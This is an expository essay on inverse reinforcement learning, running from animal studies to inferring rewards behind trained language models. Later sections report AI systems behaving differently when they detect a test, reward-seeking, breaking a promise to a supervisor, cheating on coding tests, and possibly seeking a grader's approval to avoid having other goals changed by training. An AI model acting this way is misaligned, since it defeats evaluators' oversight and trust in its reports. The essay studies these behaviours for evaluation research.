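Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1, with a delay short enough to ignore γ. At first the juice is a surprise, so the error when it arrives is +1. Once the monkey has learned what the tone means, the error is +1 at the tone and 0 at the juice. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported this pattern in macaques in 1997. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, recount that 55 to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more at unexpected rewards and at cues for reward. The same neurons fired less when an expected reward did not arrive, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived.

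Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. An animal that already expects food after one cue normally learns little about a second cue added to the first, because the food is no surprise. Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats learned about the second cue anyway.

This is good evidence that something like a prediction error drives some learning, but it doesn't show what the animal wants. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, also notes that the signal reflects the subjective value of a reward, not its physical amount. So even in a laboratory, the training reward is the brain's evaluation of the juice, and an observer of behaviour can't see that evaluation.

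Researchers have since found much that the 1997 account doesn't explain. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions behave differently, and many show nothing like a reward prediction error. Dopamine can also respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and it contributes to learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to abandon it.

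In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues taught thirsty mice that a short tone meant sugar water. Mice that waited a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn, and mice that waited ten minutes needed 8.8, so the total training time was about the same. If an observer inferred reward from the size of the updates and used the one-minute group's learning rate for the ten-minute group, it would overestimate the reward about tenfold.

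Burke and colleagues favour a retrospective account, in which a reward prompts an animal to learn what preceded it. The dispute is still open. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends this account against an experiment by Qian and colleagues, in which unsignalled rewards weakened a learned association more than signalled ones did. It suggests that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly the same cue, which would protect the association when the rewards are signalled.

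The evidence on human learning is less favourable to the standard model. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants. The best explanation combined fast working memory with a slower, habit-like process, and neither was standard reinforcement learning. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) examines a task in which people choose repeatedly among four keys for points. The latest payout replaced the old value of the chosen key. If a key valued at 80 points then paid 20, a person would value it at 20, whereas a standard learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would value it at 74.

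These are short laboratory tasks with few options, so they don't show that people never learn gradually from reward. But a habit-like process leads a person to repeat an action because they have done it before, regardless of the outcome. An observer whose behavioural model doesn't include habit will infer a preference from the repetition.

### Worms that seek a temperature

Biologists have used IRL on animals whose rewards nobody knows in advance. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) studied the roundworm *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20°C, some with food and some without, then placed 80 to 150 at a time on a foodless plate that was warmer at one end. They tracked each worm for an hour and described its state by the temperature and its rate of change.

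Their behavioural model includes inertia, since a moving worm can't turn instantly:

P(next state) is proportional to P(drifting there without effort) × exp(value of next state)

The inferred value function for the fed worms peaked at 20°C with no change in temperature. Below 20°C, the worms favoured warming, and above it they favoured cooling. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. The starved worms did too, but their inferred value was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it, and they steered by temperature alone, not by its rate of change.

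Yamaguchi and colleagues checked the result in several ways:

- A model with both numbers predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone.
- Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered near 20°C.
- The same analysis of 1,000 shuffled datasets did not produce the two tendencies by chance.
- Killing a pair of neurons that sense changes in temperature removed the part of the strategy that depended on those changes.

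The last check is the most persuasive because it uses knowledge about the worm that did not come from watching it move. It confirms what the worm responds to, but it doesn't show why the worm values 20°C.

The likely reason is that fed worms learn to associate 20°C with eating. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest this, and also that the tendency to follow lines of constant temperature may be innate, but they did not test the hypothesis. If it is right, food was the training reward, 20°C is the acquired goal, and IRL recovered the acquired goal. IRL could hardly have recovered the food reward, because there was no food on the plate and the observer's description of the worm's state did not include food. An AI that served the fed worm according to this reward function would keep it at 20°C but would not feed it, so the worm would starve.

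### Mice in a labyrinth

Mice in a maze may want several things in the course of an hour. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, therefore let the reward change over time. They used recordings of two groups of ten mice that explored a labyrinth with 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could drink at a water port at one of the dead ends. The other group was not thirsty and had no port. The model describes the reward as a sum of a few fixed maps of the maze, each with a weight that drifts slowly:

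reward of a place at time t = sum over maps of (weight of the map at t × value of the place on that map)

For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, which led home. Water mattered most at the start of a trip, but home mattered more after about six seconds. For the other group, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which had rewards in many places but not at home.

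The researchers tested the model mainly on prediction, and in both groups it predicted held-out trips much better than IRL methods with a fixed reward. The port also allowed a partial check on the inferred reward, because thirsty mice should want to go there. The inferred reward was high at the port for the thirsty mice, and no higher than average at the same spot for the mice that had no port. The explore map had no such check. The study also does not compare behaviour during and after learning, because Ashwood and colleagues left out roughly the first 25 trips by each animal when they grouped similar trips for analysis.

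Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the thirsty mice's movements in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, using long stretches instead of short, similar trips. They found three modes, "water", "home" and "explore", whereas Ashwood and colleagues had found two maps for the same animals. The number of wants that researchers infer for a mouse using IRL therefore depends partly on how they divide the recordings.

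Ke and colleagues also let the reward depend on where the mouse had just been, which improved predictions. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse gained nothing by staying. In the explore mode, a mouse already at the port got an inferred reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, and a mouse arriving from elsewhere got 0.7.

Ke and colleagues then tried a check that does not depend on behaviour, using a second dataset in which researchers measured dopamine in part of the brain while mice wandered around an empty arena. They inferred five reward maps from the mice's sequence of actions, such as sniffing, grooming and running, and compared each map with the average dopamine levels. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.48.

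It is hard to know how strongly a correct reward map should correlate with dopamine. If dopamine signals a prediction error, it should barely respond to a reward the mouse fully expects, so even a perfectly inferred reward would correlate with it only weakly. The measurements also came from the dorsolateral striatum, whereas Dudhabhate and Costa locate the clearest prediction errors in a different pathway. The two higher correlations are encouraging, but they don't establish that the maps are right.

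### Which of the two should an AI serve?

Butlin (2021) points out in *AI alignment and human reward* that people value things in several ways. They have desires and preferences, and if they are reinforcement learners, they also have reward functions. Sezener (2015) proposes that a person's values are their reward function, meaning the program that generates their rewards. The AI would infer this program from the person's actions, giving simpler programs a higher prior probability.

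An AI could serve the cook's training reward in this sense by praising every meal, including the toast. A defender could reply that the cook's real reward function must include whatever makes hollow praise unsatisfying. That may be true, but the AI would still have to work out from behaviour alone which program computes that reward, and many programs would fit.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that values are concepts the brain forms by grouping together situations that have led to reward. Such a concept acquires a positive feeling, so the person comes to value it for its own sake. Concepts that keep their appeal after the original reward stops are intrinsic values, and those that lose it are instrumental values. By this definition, dinner is an intrinsic value for the cook who goes on cooking alone and an instrumental one for the cook who gives up.

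Sotala's main argument against using choices alone is that they can misrepresent what someone cares about. In one experiment, children pointed at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five, and so got two. An observer who took that choice at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

An AI built on Sotala's account would first find a person's sources of reward, such as food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the concepts that the person had learned to associate with feelings through these rewards, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living with it, and so how much they would come to value it.

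That last step reintroduces the training reward, since most people would come to value a highly addictive drug if they lived with it. Sotala's safeguard is to have the AI apply the person's present values to its own actions, so that it may not rewrite someone's brain unless they would approve. The AI could still improve its results by making people less demanding. Sotala notes that people may end up with different values depending on the order in which they think through their dilemmas, and would let the AI nudge them towards the values that are easiest to satisfy if their current values allow it.

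Sotala also concedes that the account is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against desires they endorse, as when an addict who wants to quit keeps using.

**Innate drives and learned desires.** Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar division in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). In his account, evolved circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives such as hunger, pain and some social instincts. These drives train the rest of the brain over a person's lifetime. A desire to become a good cook is learned, and the person who has it may not know about the drive that produced it.

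This explains how someone can refuse a reward, for instance by declining a drug they know would feel wonderful. But the two parts never fully separate, because people don't stop learning. *two notions of a goal* makes this point using "success metrics" for the standard that feedback applies and "target states" for what the agent aims at. An agent whose training has ended only pursues its targets, whereas a person also revises them along the way. A learned desire that the drives never reward may fade, as it did in the second cook. An AI that fixed a person's desires as they stood on one day would therefore be serving desires that the person was still revising.

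Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the computations in an agent that led to it, and that this doesn't make reward the thing the agent seeks. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Similarly, the cook could either serve a bought meal as their own and enjoy the compliments, or cook an excellent meal that nobody will ever hear about. If they reliably choose to cook, they are not optimising praise, even though praise taught them to cook.

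Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm adjusts behaviour after the agent acts and does not plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. An algorithm that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the highest does aim at reward. People plan as well as react, so Turner's argument, made with trained AI systems in mind, can't establish whether people aim at reward. It does show that one can't infer an agent's goal from its training signal without looking at how the agent makes choices.

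Acquired goals seem a better target than the training reward for an AI that serves a person. The cook would recognise that they want good dinners, and would probably object to a machine that maximised praise. The training reward is still useful evidence, because it helps predict which goals will last and which new ones the person will form. Acquired goals also include cravings that people wish they didn't have, so an AI would need to know which goals a person endorses. Behaviour gives only indirect evidence of that, such as an addict's visits to a clinic.

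### Wants that don't fit a reward function

Both targets assume that a reward function can represent what the person wants. Some simple wants have no such representation. Suppose someone buys breakfast and then lunch, each from either the café or the bakery, and wants only to use the same shop both times. Let the reward depend on the meal and the shop:

- For café–café to beat café–bakery, lunch at the café must have a higher reward than lunch at the bakery.
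- For bakery–bakery to beat bakery–café, lunch at the bakery must have a higher reward than lunch at the café.

No numbers satisfy both conditions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the general problem, defining a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of paths. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no reward function over states and actions can capture.

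The usual remedy is to include the relevant history in the state. If the lunchtime state records where the person had breakfast, a reward of 1 for a matching lunch solves the problem. Ke and colleagues did this by including the mouse's previous location. But the number of states grows quickly with the length of the history, and recording 30 past choices between two shops already requires about a billion states. An observer would see almost none of them, so it would have to assume how rewards in different states are related.

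Memory does not help with every kind of want. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), Skalse and Abate found that an ordinary reward function can't express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks that involve attitudes to risk, or most tasks that concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a person may want to be able to get home at any time, whether or not they go. An observer could reward every place from which home is now reachable, but those rewards would be wrong as soon as a road closed.

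A philosophical objection also applies, even to a reward function with unlimited memory. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values, because people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a single scale leaves out. Sotala gives an example from American law, which once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress and the Supreme Court decided that this right had to stop at some height. A ranking of the old options could not have guided them, because the decision depended on why people had wanted the right.

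A single scale also requires that any two options be comparable. Someone torn between becoming a chef and becoming a lawyer may still be torn after a small rise in lawyers' pay. If the two careers had exactly equal rewards, the rise would settle the question. An observer who sees people in this position choose each career half the time will infer a tie, and an AI that acted on this inference would steer them all toward law after the small rise.

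Defenders of reward functions can answer that every model simplifies, and that a rough scale may be good enough for choosing a route or a restaurant. This is a fair defence of IRL for narrow tasks, where the options are similar and mistakes do little harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects would agree on. The AI would still have to learn those standards, partly from what people do and approve of.

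## What does IRL find when the observed agent is a trained AI?

The developers of an AI system know its training reward exactly, whereas nobody has a record of the reward function that evolution gave people. An observer can therefore infer a reward from the AI's behaviour alone and compare it with the training reward, which makes these systems one of the best tests of IRL outside simulated mazes. If the two rewards agree, the method has probably worked. If they disagree, either the inference has failed or it has correctly found a goal that the AI acquired in training and that differs from the training reward.

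### The behavioural objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses the term *behavioural objective* for what a trained system appears to pursue, and defines it as the objective that perfect IRL would recover from the system's behaviour.

An early reader objected that nobody knows what perfect IRL would be. The definition doesn't specify whether the method assumes an optimal agent or one with biases, what counts as an action, or how to choose between reward functions that fit the training data equally well. The paper had presented the definition as a more formal version of the idea, but a coauthor conceded that it was not more formal.

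The missing tie-breaking rule matters in practice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, a reward for the coin and a reward for running right predict the same moves. An observer who expects agents to want objects will infer the coin reward, while one who prefers the simplest rule may infer the reward for running right. The behavioural objective therefore depends partly on the observer until someone moves the coin.

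### Recovering the reward behind a language model

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL to language models whose training reward they had chosen themselves. They used RLHF to train two small Pythia models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier's score in place of human ratings. They then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic text from the trained model higher, by a wide margin, than toxic text from the original.

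Two later studies extended the idea. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used a Bayesian method on seven models and updated the posterior in five rounds, each with new data. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover five reward models from the behaviour of Llama-2-7B. In all three studies, the inferred reward scores a whole reply at once, so the observer doesn't have to work out how earlier words set up later ones.

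| Study | Size of models | Training reward | How well the inferred reward did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 million and 410 million parameters | Toxicity classifier | Labelled 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly |
| Bou and colleagues | 70 million to 8 billion | Toxicity classifier | Preferred the trained model's reply in 75% of pairs (1 billion) and 77% (8 billion) |
| Bou and colleagues | 1 billion and 8 billion | Helpfulness model | Preferred the trained model's reply in 73% of pairs |
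| Beigi and colleagues | 7 billion | Five reward models | Agreed with the true reward on 84 to 88% of pairs |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The first row is also less impressive than it looks. Both inferred rewards labelled sentences slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the training reward, so they can't have been faithful copies of it. The researchers had also sorted the text into toxic and non-toxic, and so had given the observer the difference to look for. An auditor who didn't know the purpose of the training would not have that help.

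**Retraining.** A harder test is to train the original model again, this time on the inferred reward. That reward may be right about most replies but wrong about a few unusual ones, and reinforcement learning will tend to find those. With the 70-million-parameter model, Joselowitz and colleagues' inferred reward passed this test. The rate of toxic text on a standard set of prompts was 12.4% before any RLHF, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the inferred one. The larger model provides little evidence either way, because training on the true reward lowered its rate only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

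The result also depended on how well the original training had worked. When RLHF had failed to teach the smaller model a clear preference, the inferred reward labelled 50% of sentences correctly, the same as guessing, and retraining with that reward raised the rate of toxic text to 16.5%.

Bou and colleagues found that retraining a model on the inferred reward can expose errors that accuracy scores miss. After one round of inference, the retrained model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". After two or more rounds, it wrote fluent text and was about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. But when they compared one round with five, the single-round reward scored the trained model's reply higher in 76.0% of pairs and the five-round reward in 75.2%, so those figures alone would have given an auditor no reason to prefer the safer five-round reward.

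The researchers sensibly recommend checking how much the posterior has narrowed before using a reward, but a posterior narrows as data accumulate even if the behavioural model is wrong. Their method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed text features. A narrow posterior shows that the method has settled on one of these rewards, but the true reward may not be among them. The posterior was more useful for flagging unfamiliar text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the spread of the possible rewards distinguished the affected replies from clean ones far better than a toxicity score did.

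**Before and after.** The behavioural model that Beigi and colleagues use follows from how RLHF works. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If k is the strength of that penalty, ideal training leads to a version of the Boltzmann rule:

P(reply after training) is proportional to P(reply before training) × exp(reward / k)

Rearranging this gives the reward:

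reward = k × log(P after / P before) + a constant for each prompt

Suppose training raises the probability of a polite reply from 20% to 60% and cuts that of an insult from 40% to 5%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.10 and −2.08, so the polite reply must be worth 3.18 × k more than the insult. The observer still needs to know k, and can't compare replies to different prompts because the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

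The observer sees five replies to each prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original, and trains a neural network to give the trained model's reply the highest score. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model on this score. Another language model, acting as judge, chose the retrained model's replies over the first trained model's in 46 to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean it favoured neither. But direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same kind of comparison without producing a separate reward, reproduced the first trained model's behaviour slightly better.

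A separate reward is useful because people can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues split their reward into contributions from many small features and looked for those that were unusually active in bad replies. In a model that had learned to write at length, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists. In another case, retraining with a penalty on the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so developers can use it to explain a problem they have already noticed but are less likely to find a new one with it.

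### Several rewards for one model

IRL leaves the same ambiguity about the rewards of language models as about those of other agents. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the inferred reward while fitting the smaller model and found eight that separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well. Some of the eight gave large rewards for harmless text, while others gave large penalties for toxic text.

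Part of this difference may not matter, since subtracting a constant from every reward turns a bonus for harmless text into a penalty for toxic text. The researchers regard the variety as a strength, because each version could reflect a different human preference and a developer could choose among them. That is a reasonable way to generate options, but it doesn't help an auditor, because the experiment had only one true reward and the observer couldn't tell which version was closest to it.

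In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs of replies that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their algorithm requires a wider gap between the two replies' scores in these pairs. They report that retraining on the resulting reward lowers toxicity more than retraining on a reward from standard IRL, and almost as much as retraining on the true reward.

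They also prove that the extra requirement shrinks the set of rewards that fit, but this result is weaker than it sounds. If a reward function already ranks every pair correctly, multiplying its rewards by a large enough number will satisfy the requirement without changing any preference. The requirement completely excludes only preferences that treat two replies as equally good, and those preferences are correct when the replies really are equally good.

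### What the AI will do after a change

Auditors mostly want to know how an AI will act in untested conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far an observer can predict this from past behaviour. Their observer has more information than IRL usually provides, because it sees the results of the AI's decisions, including how much utility each one produced. They assume that the AI chooses whatever it believes is best and is right about the effects of each decision in its training environment. The observer can't see the AI's *world model*, its picture of what causes what.

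In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure has two possible levels, and 40% of patients are at the first level. Treatment A works for all of those patients and treatment B for half of them. Now suppose every patient starts taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at the first level. Nobody knows how the treatments will work for the other 60% of patients once their blood pressure has changed, so the possible success rates are wide:

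treatment A: between 40% and 100%

treatment B: between 20% and 80%

Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that chooses between treatments A and B for patients on a new drug. Given everything the AI has done and seen, A could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than B to 80 points better. They construct two world models that both fit this evidence. In one, A works for 80% of these patients and B for 20%. In the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI believes, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

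In general, an observer can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact for changes that fix a variable at a known value. Whenever the condition fails, some world model that fits the evidence would lead the AI to make the decision the observer is trying to rule out. With the same success rates at the first level, the observer could rule out treatment B if more than two-thirds of patients had been at that level from the start.

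The next table shows what happens in the medical example when the observer knows less about the AI or about the change. A positive number in either column would let the observer rule out one of the treatments.

| Situation | Lower bound on A's advantage over B | Lower bound on B's advantage over A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about its training environment are exactly right | −0.40 | −0.80 |
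| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which counts at least 90% of measured successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| An unknown change leaves 90% of patients at the first level | −0.55 | −1 |
| The AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer has no information about how | −1 | −1 |

The third row covers an AI that has acquired a goal different from the measured one. The observer can still infer something about the AI's choices, but only if it knows how closely the two goals were related during training. Otherwise, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can learn nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it will do after the change.

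These are worst cases, because they allow for every world model that fits, however strange. An observer with good reasons to favour some of those models can predict more. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten when the observer has seen the AI in several environments, or knows something about what causes what. This agrees with the earlier results on identifying rewards, but here the observer knows what the AI was trying to achieve and still can't predict its actions, because it doesn't know what the AI believes.

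### An AI that can tell it is being tested

More data from the same tests may not help if the AI behaves differently when someone is testing it. Suppose a delivery robot turns right to the bakery whenever an inspector's van is parked at the fork, and otherwise turns left to the café. An observer who watches only from the van will infer that the robot values the bakery, and watching for longer will only increase the observer's confidence.

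*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this argument in general form, for an AI whose policy depends on the conversation so far and on a signal correlated with being tested. An evaluator cannot distinguish two AIs with different goals if they would produce the same results, with the same probabilities, in every test the evaluator runs. Passing the tests therefore shows only that the AI belongs to a group that behaves well under those tests, and members of the group may act very differently elsewhere.

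This goes beyond the ambiguity in standard IRL, where the observer can at least assume that the agent would have acted the same way unobserved. Adding "the van is here" to the state would make the robot's policy consistent again. But the observer would then have no data from states without the van, so the robot's behaviour there would remain unknown.

An AI can behave differently under evaluation even if the signal that it is being evaluated is unreliable and it has no intent to deceive. For example, a model overfitted to the style of test questions may behave worse on ordinary ones. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when an equivalent prompt did not. This shows that a real language model can behave this way, but not that ordinary training produces such a model.

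Tests can still find faults, and the argument doesn't apply if the AI can't tell a test from normal use. Santos-Grueiro concludes that when the AI can tell the difference, evaluators need evidence from inside the model as well as from its answers.

### Changing what a model believes

An observer can tell two explanations of an agent's behavior apart by moving the coin, or by adding walls to a maze, as Amin and Singh suggested. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, did something similar with language models by changing the models' beliefs. Their method also addresses cases where two explanations fit the same behavior, though they don't describe it as IRL.

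During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs. One model may do what its developers want, while another is *reward-seeking* and does whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two behave identically. The method makes them differ:

1. Generate thousands of realistic documents, such as memos and news articles, which imply that the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite.
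2. Generate a matching set in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they do what the grader supposedly wants.

The researchers did not put the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognised that as a test. In one case, a model called the stated preference a trap and sided with the leadership. Each set of documents also has to describe both parties, because when the documents described only one, models tended to assume that the others agreed with it. Following the grader could then have been an attempt to please the user.

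Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, which moved the model towards users but did not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader. That is plausible, but a measurement biased towards the grader could have produced the same result.

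They then tested four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks more than earlier ones did.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

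| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The Boltzmann rule turns these percentages into a rough estimate of what the model values. Let g be the weight it gives to pleasing the grader, l the weight it gives to pleasing the leadership, and b everything else that favours breaking the promise. With β at 1, the logarithm of the odds of breaking it is:

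grader rewards finishing: b + g − l

grader rewards honesty: b − g + l

For the late snapshot, the two logarithms are 1.90 and −2.31, and half their difference gives g − l = 2.11. The same calculation gives 0.37 for the early snapshot. The grader's advantage over the leadership grew more than fivefold on this scale, but the experiment can't determine either weight separately.

A higher β could also widen the gap, because a more decisive model would respond more strongly to every preference. The coding tests are evidence against that explanation, because the gaps changed comparatively little during training when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. Turner's point that an agent need not seek reward still holds in general, but in this run the model increasingly acted as if it did seek reward.

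The method also detected a difference between two original models and versions that cheated on coding tests as a result of training by Redwood Research, another safety organisation. On short programming tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

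Fine-tuning on the documents might change more than the intended belief, and documents about one party might be more persuasive than those about another. Differences in persuasiveness can't easily explain why late snapshots responded more than early ones to the same documents, though the trend comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also expect that more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs, and hide their preferences.

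Even if the method works perfectly, it cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval so that training will not change some other goal it has. Both would follow the grader in these experiments, but the second would have no reason to continue once the grader could no longer affect it.

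## What happens when the observer's model of the agent is wrong?

Suppose the café is worth 1 to the person at the fork and the bakery is worth 1.5, but the person is impatient and has a discount factor of 0.5. From the fork, the bakery is worth only 0.75 to them, so with β at 1 they turn left on 56% of mornings. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 has to explain the same choices:

what the person computes: 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25

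what the observer solves: 0.9 × rB − 1 = −0.25, so rB = 0.83

The observer now has the person's preference backwards. If an AI with this reward fetches breakfast, and can reach both places equally quickly, it will go to the café every time, with a regret of 0.5.

This is *misspecification*, a difference between the behavioural model the observer assumes and how the agent really acts. Partial identifiability leaves the true reward among several candidates, but misspecification can make the observer rule it out altogether. More mornings of data will only make the observer more confident in 0.83.

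Some misspecification is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, behavioural psychology and decision science. The practical question is how wrong the observer's model can be before the inferred reward stops being useful.

### Options, information and plans

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how an observer can be wrong about what the agent could do, what it knew and what it was planning.

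Suppose the path to the bakery has steps and the person uses a wheelchair. An observer who believes the person can turn either way will interpret every left turn, away from the bakery, as a sign that the person dislikes it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that being wrong about which options the agent has can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

It can also be unclear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the video doesn't show. Labeling it "hitting" and passing it to an IRL algorithm presupposes an answer. Logs of clicks and keystrokes are easier to label, but they contain little information about what people want away from a computer.

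Mistakes about what the agent knows are probably more common. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the observer starts with a 90% belief that they want coffee and a 10% belief that they just want a walk. The observer expects a person who wants a walk to go this way 50% of the time, and a person who wants coffee and knows the café is closed to go only 5% of the time. If it assumes the person knows about the closure, seeing the trip raises its belief that they wanted a walk from 10% to 53%. If it allows a 20% chance that a person who wants coffee hasn't heard about the closure, and expects such a person to make the trip 90% of the time, that belief rises only to 20%.

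An agent that forgets information is harder to model than one that never had it. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. An observer who sees only the keystrokes might conclude that this person likes resetting passwords.

An observer can misread a long-term plan because a wrong explanation can predict nearly every action. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100, an observer who thinks they enjoy boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. An observer who understands the plan but misjudges two of the days will be right 98% of the time, so a method that selects for predictive accuracy will choose the wrong account of what the person wants.

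One could object that people work differently when they have a goal in mind, and that an observer could detect this in the details of their behavior. Steinhardt and Evans accept this as reasonable, but they note that researchers once expected language models built on grammatical structure to predict text better than models that treat it as a sequence of words, and the sequence models did better. Plans are also hard to detect in the available data. Internet companies have short records of very many people, and even their long records cover only online activity. These records may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed.

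### Putting things off

People also make plans and then fail to follow them. A *hyperbolic discounter* divides a future reward, positive or negative, by 1 + k × delay. If k is 1 and delay is measured in days, a tedious day's work with a reward of −1 counts as −1 if done today but only −1/2 if put off until tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the work counts as −1 again, so the person may put it off again.

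Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last one. Writing reduces her utility by 1 whichever day she does it, and the reward for finishing falls slightly with each day of delay. A rational agent would therefore write the paper on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, an observer who assumed noisy rationality was very confident that the reward for finishing was too small to justify the effort of writing. When Alice finished on the ninth day, the observer's estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second observer, who allowed that Alice might discount hyperbolically, never became confident that the reward was too small.

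The second observer's approach comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), in which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman extended IRL to people with false beliefs and people whose choices are inconsistent over time. Skalse and Abate cite it as an early attempt to replace the usual discounting with something closer to what psychologists find. The observer considers combinations of a reward, a set of beliefs and a way of discounting, and checks how well each predicts the behaviour. Alice's delay is then evidence partly about how she discounts and only partly about what she wants.

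### How much error a model can absorb

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes the standard models tolerate. Call the observer's behavioural model f and the agent's real one g. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward that explains the agent's policy:

f(inferred reward) = observed policy = g(true reward)

The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every inferred reward that satisfies this equation is equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that inference with f would give an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that the agent never does anything that is impossible under f.

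| Observer's model | Finds the right optimal policies if the agent really… | Ranks all policies correctly if the agent really… |
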